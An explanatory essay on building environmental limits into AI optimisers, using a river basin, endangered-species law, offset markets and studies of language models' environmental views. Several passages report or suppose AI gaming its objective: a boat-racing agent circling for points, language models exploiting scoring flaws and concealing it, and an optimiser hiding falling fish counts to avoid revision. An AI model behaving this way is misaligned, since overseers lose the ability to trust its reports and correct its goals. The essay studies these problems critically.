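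*Planetary boundaries* apply the idea of a limit to the whole Earth. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009 for nine processes, including climate change, freshwater change and biodiversity loss. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026) from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) calls the boundaries "scientifically defined guardrails" and finds that humanity has crossed seven of them. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that freshwater is in the zone of increasing risk and that the integrity of the living world is already in the high-risk zone.

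Scientists use evidence about thresholds to place some boundaries, such as the one for climate change. For others, including freshwater, the risk rises gradually and scientists have to judge how much is too much, so a boundary isn't necessarily a tipping point. A global boundary also doesn't determine how much water one river may lose. Someone has to divide the world's allowance among countries and then among river basins, and different ideas of fairness produce different shares.

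### A legal limit and its exceptions

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 shows what can happen to a strict limit when it becomes expensive to keep. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that projects they carry out, authorise or fund are not likely to jeopardise a listed species.

In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this duty to the Tellico Dam. The dam was almost complete, and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Closing its gates would have flooded the only known home of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The court blocked the dam by six votes to three, holding that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

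Congress responded within months. According to Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, it amended the Act in 1978 to allow exemptions in extreme cases where a project and a species' survival conflict irreconcilably. Exemptions are decided by a committee nicknamed the "God Squad" for its power over the fate of species. It consists of six federal officials and one person from each affected state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). To grant an exemption, the committee must normally find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters regionally or nationally, and that the applicant has acted in good faith.

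The committee considered the Tellico Dam in January 1979 and unanimously refused to exempt it, largely because the dam wasn't worth even the cost of finishing it. Enforcing the limit had led to a review that showed the dam was a poor investment. Congress then exempted the dam in a separate law, and the gates closed that November. The snail darter survived, partly because biologists moved some to other rivers. They also found more elsewhere.

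The committee granted an exemption for another dam in 1979 and a second in 1992 for logging in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. This record fits the safe minimum standard fairly well, since exceptions were possible but rare. *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998), a study of endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers, also found the Act's legal framework consistent with the standard.

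On 31 March 2026, the committee voted unanimously to grant its third exemption, for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The government's fisheries service, which estimated that 51 Rice's whales remained, had found in 2025 that these activities could jeopardise the species without precautions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who requested the exemption, called it "a matter of urgent national security" and said that lawsuits under the Act threatened to halt production (TIME, 2026). The United States was then at war with Iran (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*).

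The committee used a clause that nobody had invoked before. The clause requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security, but doesn't make clear whether the usual tests still apply. The Yale Journal on Regulation (2026) reported that the committee met, voted and approved the exemption within 15 minutes. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, two economists who defend the safe minimum standard, wanted any relaxation of it to follow "a serious and searching decision process".

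Hegseth's argument was about what a court might do, and an order to stop drilling during a war could have been very costly. But companies had been producing oil while following the measures that protected the whale, so those measures cost much less than a shutdown would have. In a complaint against the exemption, Earthjustice argues that Hegseth gave no evidence of an irreconcilable conflict between protecting species and producing oil and gas.

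In June 2026 a federal court dismissed an older lawsuit over the whale's protection because the exemption had left the court nothing to decide. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, noted that several challenges to the exemption itself were still pending in July. They also warned companies that the Marine Mammal Protection Act still protects the whale and has no similar procedure for a wholesale exemption.

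A designer can learn from both laws that a limit's strength depends on who may lift it and what they have to show first. If the basin's director can suspend the 40-unit limit by declaring an emergency, without anyone calculating the cost of keeping it, the fish's safety depends on the director's judgement. A second limit under a different authority, such as a minimum river flow that the director can't change, would still give the fish some protection.

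### Where to set the threshold

So far the designer has known that the fish needs 40 units. Suppose instead that biologists think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 50. A limit of w reduces the benefit to people by 0.05(w − 30)² compared with the best plan for them. A limit of 40 reduces it by 5 and gives the fish a 50 per cent chance of survival. A limit of 45 reduces it by 11.25 and gives a 75 per cent chance, and a limit of 50 reduces it by 20 and makes survival certain.

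The choice among these limits depends on how much the designer values the fish's survival, as well as on biology. If that value is V, the best limit is 30 + V/2, up to a maximum of 50. So a limit of 40 is right for someone who values the fish at 20, and a limit of 50 is right for someone who values it at 40 or more. A designer who picks the middle of the biologists' range because it looks neutral is still putting a value on the fish.

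Errors in the threshold are more dangerous when an optimiser allocates the water. If water is worth more on the farms, the optimiser will leave the wetland exactly the minimum, so the limit has to include any safety margin. Human managers who were unsure of the threshold might have left some extra water without being told to.

### Limits that cannot all be met

Two reasonable limits can be impossible to meet together. Suppose the town needs at least 30 units for drinking and washing, and a drought cuts the river to 60. The town and the fish together need 70, so no plan satisfies both limits, and a standard solver will only report that the problem has no solution.

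The designer can prepare for this by ranking the limits, so that the optimiser first gives the town its 30 units and then does what it can for the fish. The designer can also turn each limit into a penalty for missing it, as Marxan does with its conservation targets, but this lets the optimiser miss a limit in exchange for gains elsewhere, which the limit was meant to prevent.

Instructing an optimiser to come as close as possible to a limit can also waste water. If the wetland gets the remaining 30 units, the fish dies out anyway, and the farms get nothing. Suppose instead that there are 60 units to divide between two wetlands, each with its own fish species that needs 40. Giving each wetland 30 leaves a total shortfall of 20 and kills both species. Giving one 40 and the other 20 leaves the same total shortfall but saves one species. An optimiser that minimises the total shortfall ranks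 the two plans equally, and one that minimises the largest shortfall chooses the plan that kills both species.

### Why a strict limit becomes a permitted risk

River flow varies, pumps fail and forecasts are wrong, so almost every plan carries some risk of breaking the limit. If the designer forbids any action that might break it, the optimiser may have no permitted action. Even leaving the whole river to the wetland wouldn't guarantee 40 units in an extreme drought.

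The legal and economic rules already allow for this. The Endangered Species Act forbids projects that are *likely* to jeopardise a species, and Bishop and Scott explain that the safe minimum standard in practice means survival with very high probability. A designer can write the same idea as

P(w ≥ 40) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the largest risk of a breach that the designer will allow. Suppose the farms take a fixed amount each year, so that the wetland's actual water varies around the planned amount in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that a single year below 40 kills the fish and that each year's flow is independent of the last.

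| Permitted risk per year (ε) | Water the plan must leave on average | Yearly cost compared with w = 30 | Chance that the fish survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0 | 5.0 | almost none |
| 5% | 48.2 | 16.6 | 8% |
| 1% | 51.6 | 23.4 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 55.5 | 32.4 | 95% |

A limit that holds only on average is almost worthless here. Even if the fish have only a 1 per cent chance of dying out each year, they have about a 40 per cent chance of dying out within 50 years, so the designer has to specify the period as well as the probability. No amount of water brings the risk to zero, and each further reduction takes more water, so someone must decide how much risk to accept.

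The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith identified a related problem for absolute moral rules in 2006. If a rule forbids only actions whose risk exceeds some level, it can permit several actions whose combined risk exceeds that level. In the basin, two irrigation projects might each carry a 0.8 per cent risk of killing the fish. Both pass a 1 per cent test, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6 per cent. A designer can avoid this by setting one risk budget for all projects combined. The optimiser then has to divide that budget among the projects, which compete for it as they do for water.

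### Satisficing within social and planetary boundaries

Some writers would use limits for almost everything. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pursue growth at the expense of people and nature. They propose that AI should *satisfice* instead of optimise. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word for choosing an option that is good enough, but they use it to mean meeting several thresholds at once, where exceeding one can't make up for missing another, "without pursuing any single objective to the extreme".

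O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum that people need, including health, education and energy, and its outer ring marks the planetary boundaries. An AI that satisfices would try to bring humanity into the space between the rings. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine disaster from an AI with this task than from one told to maximise national income. They think the great danger is training AI on the idea of endless growth instead of the idea of enough.

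They also support taxes on environmental damage and caps on resources such as energy and materials. A cap keeps use below a set level even if greater efficiency would otherwise lead people to use more. The wetland's limit protects it in the same way when irrigation in the basin becomes more efficient.

The proposal is strongest where an objective leaves out most of what matters. An optimiser told only to maximise farm profit dries out the wetland for the last few units of profit, and almost any set of thresholds would stop it. But more than one plan can meet the thresholds. Suppose the farms need a profit of at least 375 and the wetland needs at least 40 units. Every plan from w = 40 to w = 50 meets both thresholds. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing is more than finding a plan that meets the minimums, but they don't provide a rule for choosing among such plans. If the designer adds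 a rule, such as taking the plan with the highest profit, the system is again an optimiser with limits.

A harder case arises when no plan meets every threshold. If the farms need a profit of 440 to support everyone who depends on them, the wetland can have at most about 34.6 units of water, and the fish dies out. When exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another, the thresholds give no way to choose between the farmers and the fish. The world is in this position now. O'Neill and colleagues point out that billions of people can't meet their essential needs, while humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries. They cite evidence that societies could meet people's needs with fewer resources by changing how they provide for them. That may well be possible over decades, but an AI allocating water this year needs a rule for which failures to reduce first.

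A weaker rule avoids part of this difficulty. The Beijer Institute's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) describes an "Earth alignment" principle, under which AI should speed up the shift to a sustainable economy without crossing planetary boundaries, or at least without hindering efforts to stay within them. A system can meet the second condition even when the world has already crossed a boundary. But the rule doesn't settle whether to grow more food for hungry people when doing so would use more fresh water.

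Uncertainty can also turn a satisficer back into a maximiser. If the designer tells the system to ensure that its plan meets every threshold, the system can always reduce the risk of failure a little further, and may use large amounts of water or money to do so. The designer has to specify what probability of meeting the thresholds is good enough.

O'Neill and colleagues present satisficing as part of a wider move away from economic growth that includes changing who owns AI companies and preferring AI tools to autonomous agents. Many economists would also reject that programme, but the case for limits doesn't depend on it. A growing economy can still cap its water use, and the basin's authority can keep its limit whether or not farm profits rise.

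Finally, boundaries for the whole planet are too coarse to protect one marsh. Losing a single fish species would barely change any global measure of biodiversity, and the basin's farms use a tiny share of the world's fresh water. An AI could therefore stay inside the Doughnut and still leave the wetland dry, unless the authority also gave it a local limit.

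## What a more capable optimiser does with weights, prices and limits

A more capable optimiser can earn more from each unit of farm water, so leaving a unit in the wetland gives up more income. It can also search through far more plans, including some that score well only because of a flaw in the designer's measure.

### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when an objective omits something people care about. In their model, people care about L features of the world, such as farm income, clean water and living fish, and more of each is always better. The amount of feature i is sᵢ, which can't fall below a minimum, bᵢ. The objective, Ũ, counts only the first J features, where J is smaller than L. The optimiser's task is to

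maximise Ũ(s₁, …, s_J)

subject to C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every feature i

C is positive when a state of the world would need more resources than exist. It increases with each of the L features, so they compete for the same resources. By the theorem, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the objective omits is at its minimum in that state.

The proof is that if an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the score, then raise the score by using the freed resources to increase a counted feature. In the basin, the objective counts farm water (f) and omits wetland water (w), and C is f + w − 100. Wetland water ends at zero, as it did when the designer gave the optimiser only the profit formula.

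A second theorem gives conditions under which reducing an omitted feature to its minimum is disastrous. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and the omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. Full optimisation then pushes people's welfare below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but the objective counts only the first two. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two of the four features the objective counts.

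*The Policy Cliff* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models trained by reinforcement learning. A model can behave optimally under an incomplete training reward and still fall short on the complete one.

### Which assumptions fit an ecosystem

The assumption of shared resources fits land, water and conservation money well, but it fails where a feature the optimiser counts depends on one it omits. If the farms needed insects from the marsh to pollinate their crops, draining the marsh would lower farm profit, and the optimiser would keep as much marsh as the crops needed. The marsh gets this instrumental protection whenever the optimiser's model includes the services it provides.

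The assumption that more is always better fits less well, since a larger marsh can mean more mosquitoes. Full optimisation is also an idealisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost surely doesn't satisfy its objective exactly, because its data and computing power are limited. But a designer can't assume that the shortfall will favour the wetland.

Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second theorem covers only cases where an omitted feature can fall low enough. In practice, the feature may reach its minimum before then, which limits the damage. Suppose people in the basin value only farm profit and the wetland's services, priced at 3 per unit. If the wetland starts with 30 units, the profit-only optimiser lowers the total value from 545 to 500. If it starts with 80 units, the total rises from 420 to 500, although the wetland still ends up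 dry. Neth also points out that the theorem's condition excludes any value scale that limits how bad things can get, and an incomplete objective can clearly do harm on such a scale.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the incomplete objective then eventually leaves people worse off. The condition applies to the basin if its people think no amount of farm profit could make up for a dry wetland. If they would accept a large enough gain, a more capable optimiser may be able to produce it, and the condition fails.

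These results concern where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the theorem to objectives that include every feature but weight them wrongly. If a state is one where no feature can be increased without reducing another, some objective that counts every feature will lead an optimiser there, however little people value that state. In one example, a restaurant agent's objective counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, and the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. In the basin, every division of the 100 units of water is such a state, so including the wetland in the objective doesn't guarantee it any particular share.

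Testing an objective on most cases doesn't remove the danger. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible switch settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent can agree with its designers about the value of the three safe settings but give the crash setting the highest value, and so choose it. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them.

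### The basin with farms five times as productive

Suppose the optimiser finds crops, planting dates and irrigation schedules that make every unit of farm water five times as profitable. Farm profit becomes 50f − 0.25f², and the last unit of farm water adds 0.5w to profit instead of 0.1w. The table compares five instructions, all with the wetland's services priced at 3 per unit.

| Instruction | Wetland water before | Wetland water after | The fish, after |
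|---|---|---|---|
| Services only | 30 | 6 | dies out |
| Services, plus a terminal weight of 1 per unit | 40 | 8 | dies out |
| Services, plus a terminal term of 40 ln w | 40 | 12 | dies out |
| Services, plus a terminal term of 10 ln(w − 40) | 46 | 41 | survives |
| Services, with the limit w ≥ 40 | 40 | 40 | survives |

The second instruction values the wetland for its own sake, but this gains it only 2 units more than the services alone.

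The third instruction uses a logarithm (ln), so each unit of wetland water counts for more as the wetland shrinks. The term adds 40/w to the value of the last unit, or 1 when the wetland has 40 units and about 3.2 when it has 12.4. This slows the decline but doesn't stop it at 40, because nothing in the formula changes at that level.

The fourth term is also terminal, but it falls without limit as w approaches 40 from above, so the optimiser never lets w fall below 40, however much the farms could earn. A designer who cares only about people could write the same term if the town's flood protection collapsed below 40 units.

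The form of the term therefore matters more than whether the designer calls it terminal or instrumental. For example, a single payment of 200 for the fish's survival easily saved them when the farms were less productive. Now keeping 40 units instead of 6 costs 289, so the optimiser lets the fish die out. An instrumental payment of 300, for a service that fails below 40 units, would save them.

The limit holds, but its cost has risen from 5 to 289 and its shadow price from 1 to 17.

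### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

The choice between "terminal" and "instrumental" does matter when a designer rewards a means as if it were an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show that even a small reward of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states: a common state where the agent usually spends a long time, an intermediate state with a penalty of 1, and a goal state with a large reward. The agent must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and then it returns to the common state. If the designer also gives the intermediate state a small reward, the agent may stay there permanently.

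Suppose a fish hatchery's staff must wait about 100 months for enough wild adults, then spend a month rearing young fish at a cost of 1, and then release them, which is worth 20. A designer adds a reward of 2 for each month of rearing because rearing leads to release, so a month of rearing scores 1 after its cost. The full cycle now scores 21 in 102 months, or about 0.2 a month. Keeping the same fish in tanks scores 1 a month, so the optimiser never releases them, which costs the basin 1 a month and brings it no benefit.

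A system that learns its objective from people's choices can make this mistake even if no one writes it into the objective. People choose the hatchery because they expect it to lead to more wild fish. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards can infer from such choices that people value the hatchery itself. Their proof covers one simple environment, and they argue more informally that the problem arises elsewhere. It is most likely when the real goal is rarely achieved and the step towards it is easy to repeat, as is often the case when restoring a wild population.

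### Meeting the letter of the instruction

The more a limit costs to meet, the stronger the optimiser's reason to satisfy only its wording. Suppose the basin's authority measures wetland water at a gauge upstream of the marsh. The optimiser could send 40 units past the gauge, then pump 34 of them back to the farms below it. If the pumps cost 50 a year, this isn't worthwhile when meeting the limit costs 5, but it saves 239 when meeting the limit costs 289.

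Other measures have their own weaknesses:

- An optimiser rewarded for the number of species can let the endemic fish die out and stock the marsh with three foreign species, for a gain of two. Fletcher (2025), in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, reviews why the number of species in an area is a poor measure for many conservation purposes.
- If the rule is only that the fish must not die out, a few dozen in a tank will satisfy it.
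- If the target is flooded area, a shallow reservoir with a plastic lining counts as much as a living marsh.
- An index of how closely wildlife resembles its undisturbed state may rise if the optimiser removes people from the marsh, including families who have cut reeds there for generations.

A more powerful search is more likely to find these flaws. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a faulty sensor that adds 1,000 to its score, while no other plan can gain more than 50. An official who compares ten plans will almost certainly miss the plans that exploit the fault. A system that compares ten million will find about ten of them and choose one.

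Economists and computer scientists call this Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple version in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, pushing the measure higher does little harm. But if very large errors are more common than very large real gains, higher scores among the top-scoring plans go with worse results. A designer would need to know how often extreme errors occur, which is hard to learn from data collected in ordinary years.

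AI agents already exploit flaws in their tasks. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an agent that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The agent learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Neth notes that language models also exploit flaws in the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks, and conceal this.

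### What offset markets deliver

The best evidence on how people respond to environmental scores comes from *biodiversity offsets*, which compensate for damage in one place with conservation work in another. *A Quantitative Approach to Biodiversity Offset Multipliers* reports that more than 100 countries have offset policies, and cites a Canadian study in which 62.5 per cent of offsets led to a net loss of habitat productivity.

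Since early 2024, England has required most new construction projects to leave biodiversity at least 10 per cent higher than before on an official metric, and to maintain the gain for 30 years. This policy is called biodiversity net gain. Developers who can't achieve it on their own site buy units from landowners who improve habitat elsewhere. The metric scores existing habitat as

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

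Distinctiveness scores 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on how rare and important the type of habitat is. Condition scores 1, 2 or 3, and strategic significance raises the total by up to 15 per cent for habitats that meet local priorities. A hectare of medium-distinctiveness grassland in good condition therefore scores 12, while a hectare of the most distinctive habitat in poor condition scores 8. The metric lowers the score of new habitat that is hard to create or slow to mature.

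*Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market* (Duffus, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2026) examines all 84 offsets that landowners registered in the market's first 16 months, covering 2,819 hectares in total. One habitat, "other neutral grassland", made up 44 per cent of the planned area. It is common and easy to create, and on former cropland it is one of the two habitats that earn the most units per hectare.

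| Habitat | Planned net increase in area (hectares) |
|---|---|
| Grassland | 553.33 |
| Heathland | 378.80 |
| Woodland | 116.14 |
| Wetland | 1.06 |

The lower scores for difficult habitats are meant to discourage damage, because a developer who destroys such a habitat must replace it with a larger area. But they also discourage landowners from creating these habitats. The landowners haven't broken any rule, and some of the grassland adds to habitat types that England's protected areas cover poorly. The market is also young, and developers had bought only about 2 per cent of the registered area. Still, a designer who used this metric as an objective should expect a lot of grassland and almost no new marsh.

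The metric may also be a poor guide to the wildlife within a habitat. In *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity* (2025), Duffus, Atkins and colleagues trapped beetles, spiders and other ground-dwelling invertebrates on English farmland and grassland, using 14 plots in 2022 and 22 others in 2023. A plot's score for distinctiveness and condition had no reliable relationship with the number of animals or the number of species. The team found seven nationally scarce species on plots ranging from the lowest distinctiveness to the highest. With so few plots, the study could have missed a modest relationship, and it didn't test wetlands or birds. But if a score can't reliably separate good plots from bad ones, an optimiser has many ways to raise it without helping wildlife.

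### Credits for losses that would not have happened

An offset can also earn credit for something its owner would have done anyway. In *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (2023), zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues tested this in the Australian state of Victoria, using satellite images of woody vegetation from 2008 to 2018. Offsets covering 2,702 hectares were already almost completely wooded and earned credits mainly by preventing losses, while offsets covering another 501 hectares had room for more vegetation.

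The researchers first compared the offsets with land that had similar soil, rainfall, slope and road access, and found that the offsets with room to grow had gained an extra 138 to 180 hectares of woody vegetation. But people who sign up for offsets may already look after their land better than their neighbours do, so the researchers also compared the offsets with land whose owners joined the scheme later. The extra gain fell to between 19 and 97 hectares, and it disappeared when they excluded one unusual plot. Neither comparison showed that the wooded offsets had prevented any loss.

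Victoria's scheme encouraged landowners to join by giving them some credits for past management. These credits brought no ecological gain, but an optimiser rewarded for credits would look for them first. The satellite images couldn't measure the condition of the vegetation, and the researchers had no data on the land that developers cleared in exchange, so they think a net gain is unlikely but can't rule it out.

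Zu Ermgassen and colleagues also summarise other evaluations. American wetland offsets from 1995 to 2000 mostly produced real gains, but the policy as a whole still lost an average of 1,600 acres of wetland a year. In New South Wales, existing offsets would need an estimated 146 years to prevent as much deforestation as the associated developments had caused. The most encouraging case is a mine in Madagascar, whose offset is on track to prevent as much deforestation as the mine caused. That project had ample resources and a method designed for the site, and people were clearing the surrounding forest quickly, so there were losses to prevent.

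Offset markets show that people pursuing a score can drift from its purpose without intending to. These markets involve many buyers, sellers and regulators, so they are only a rough guide to what one AI system would do. But an optimiser would search more thoroughly for ways to raise the score without serving its purpose.

### Limiting the search

Since harder optimisation makes these problems worse, one remedy is to optimise less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, but a designer has no simple way to find that amount.

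Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring share of actions instead of always taking the top one. This makes a rare and disastrous plan less likely, but it offers little protection when nearly every high-scoring plan harms the same thing, such as the basin's wetland. Suppose the objective is farm profit and the possible plans are spread evenly from w = 0 to w = 100. The best tenth of plans leave the wetland between 0 and 10 units, so the fish always dies out. If the system chooses from the best half, it leaves 40 units or more only a fifth of the time, and reduces farm profit by an average of about 42 out of 500.

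### Using several independent measures

A plan that exploits a flaw in one measure may still fail another. The authority could measure the water leaving the marsh, count young fish born in the wild, and survey the native plants. Pumping the water back to the farms would fail the first test, and keeping the fish in tanks would fail the second. Duffus (2025), in *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview*, similarly recommends supplementing England's habitat metric with species monitoring.

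The way the designer combines the measures affects which plan the optimiser chooses. Suppose water, plants and fish are each scored from 0 to 100 and the objective is the average. A plan that scores 100 for water and plants but 0 for fish averages 67, so it beats a plan that scores 60 on all three. Requiring a minimum score on each measure would prevent that, but it would also bring back the problems of limits, including years when no plan can meet every minimum.

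Extra measures take time and money. Duffus, Atkins and colleagues collected 252 trap samples to survey 22 plots in 2023, and a commercial laboratory identified many of the species from their DNA. The measures must also have different sources of error. If all three relied on the same model of the river, one mistake in the model could make all three wrong.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that combining several measures could make the result more reliable, but leaves open how best to combine them. Neth points out that a set of measures can still omit whatever nobody knows how to measure.

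### Penalising side effects

A designer could tell the optimiser to change as little as possible apart from its task, instead of listing everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in its ideal form. If the optimiser keeps every feature the objective omits exactly as it was, and the objective values the counted features as people do, every gain in the score is a real gain.

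In the basin, however, farm water has to come from the wetland, so the optimiser can't help the farms without a side effect. A penalty on each unit of change is more practical, but it works like a price. If the wetland starts with 40 units, a penalty of 1 per unit is enough to keep it there at the farms' original productivity. If the farms become five times as productive, the penalty has to be 17 per unit.

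A penalty on all change can also prevent repairs. Suppose earlier managers had reduced the wetland to 20 units. At the original productivity, people would gain 5 if the optimiser raised it to 30. But the first extra unit is worth only 1 more in the wetland than on the farms, so a penalty of 1 per unit would keep the wetland at 20.

The designer must also decide what to measure change against. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the world with what it would have been without the AI system. If the 50-unit wetland would have lost 2 units a year anyway, that rule allows it to fall below 40 in the sixth year. Measuring change from the original 50 units would require the optimiser to reverse the decline, even if a drying climate caused it.

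Conservationists have the same difficulty with offsets. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* modelled whether offsets could achieve no net loss of biodiversity against different baselines. When the baseline was a fixed date in the past, offsets were less likely to succeed where biodiversity was already declining. When it was what would have happened without the development, offsets could succeed only where biodiversity was declining, because elsewhere there were no losses for them to prevent.

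The hardest part is detecting the changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it's difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. For example, a penalty on changes in water level wouldn't apply to a new fish disease.

### Letting people revise the objective

The last remedy is to treat the objective as a draft. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's objective to a contract, and argue that designers should expect the objective to be incomplete and plan to revise it. People rarely write complete contracts because they can't foresee everything, and describing every case would cost too much. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

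Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory gives some support to revision, but only under demanding conditions. If the optimiser can waste resources, even a short run can do more harm than good, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that it reduces a feature omitted from its objective only when doing so helps a feature that the objective includes.

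They then define a feature's *sensitivity* as the welfare people gain from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. If the objective counts the features with the highest sensitivity, any small enough increase in the score also increases welfare. People then check the new state, choose the features again, and repeat. If the objective instead counts the most and least sensitive features at each step, and the optimiser keeps all the others constant, the process ends at the best possible state.

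Suppose the basin's wetland starts with 60 units of water, at the original productivity. Another unit is worth 6 on the farms and 3 in the wetland, so the authority tells the optimiser to increase farm water. If the optimiser moves 5 units a year and officials review the results annually, they can stop it when the wetland has 40 units left and save the fish. But if it moves 25 units between reviews, the wetland will be down to 35 units at the next review, too late to save the fish.

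The theory includes this warning, since it requires the optimiser to change the world slowly compared with how quickly people can react. But it doesn't cover extinction, because it assumes that welfare changes smoothly, and the loss of the fish is sudden and permanent. Revision works best for things people can restore, such as river flow, and needs to be combined with a firm limit for things they can't.

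Neth mainly objects that the method requires people to measure every feature and know how much each one matters. People who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding version would stop the optimiser whenever things seem to be getting worse, so that people can write a better objective. But ecological damage can take years to show. If adult fish live for ten years, their numbers may look healthy long after the young have stopped surviving. Officials may also struggle to tell whether the optimiser, a drought or a disease caused the decline.

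Revision also depends on the system allowing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an agent that expects people to change its objective may withhold information to keep the original one. The basin's optimiser would have a reason to hide falling fish numbers if reporting them led officials to raise the limit. The authority would need fish counts from someone the optimiser doesn't control.

Finally, the people who revise an objective may weaken it. Duffus, zu Ermgassen and colleagues report that developments smaller than one hectare bought about 38 per cent of the units sold in England's offset market. The government has proposed exempting more of these developments and making it easier for the rest to achieve net gain on their own sites, which could reduce demand for offsets. It also planned to extend the policy to major infrastructure from November 2026, which could increase demand.

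The basin's authority could let officials raise the wetland's limit immediately but lower it only after a full review, because lowering it by mistake could kill the fish before anyone notices.

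## Testing how language models treat ecosystems

The optimiser discussed so far pursues only the objective its designer wrote. A language model also has priorities it learned in training. Organisations already use these models to write sustainability reports and support decisions, as Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues note in *Greener Than Humans?* (2026). If the basin's authority asks a language model to divide the river and its instructions don't mention the marsh, the model's learned priorities may determine how much water the marsh gets. The authority can only discover those priorities by testing the model.

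Researchers have tested language models' statements about nature, the prices implied by their choices, and their behaviour when protecting nature requires giving something up or someone presses them to stop. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Answers to an environmental survey

Kunkel and colleagues asked 31 models 17 questions from a survey of environmental attitudes that Germany runs every two years. Some questions were about feelings, such as worry about the environment future generations will inherit, and others about beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 2,552 people who took the survey in 2024.

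Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the German public's average on both feelings and beliefs, and four scored below it on both. But 22 were within one standard deviation of the average, so their answers wouldn't stand out among the public's. A model's size, release year and country of origin had no systematic relationship with its answers.

The models seemed less green when the questions were about money. Most put the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros. The models' prices for nitrogen and phosphorus pollution ranged from a few euros to thousands. When the researchers asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions. Kunkel and colleagues are cautious about interpreting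 these prices, and a designer shouldn't copy them into an optimiser's objective.

The answers also changed with the user's politics. The researchers tested three models by adding statements such as "I am an economically liberal politician in a major party", or by assigning the same role to the model. This role tended to make the answers less green, while the role of someone working for a social and environmental justice group made them greener. When the user had the role, the answers moved by an average of 1.93 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2, measured as a distance across two 10-point scales. The first two shifts are large, since the original scores of all 31 models fell between about 6 and 10. Two officials with different politics could therefore ask the same model about the same marsh and each get advice closer to their own views.

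### Prices implied by choices

In *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?*, Jaung used choice experiments from 21 countries, in which people had chosen between environmental improvements with different costs. Jaung gave the same choices to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and worked out the willingness to pay implied by the models' answers.

The models put higher prices on nature than people had. They gave especially high values to nature's existence and to leaving it for future generations. The gap between models and people was largest in Western countries. The three models also differed from one another, so a designer who switches models may unintentionally change the price put on a marsh.

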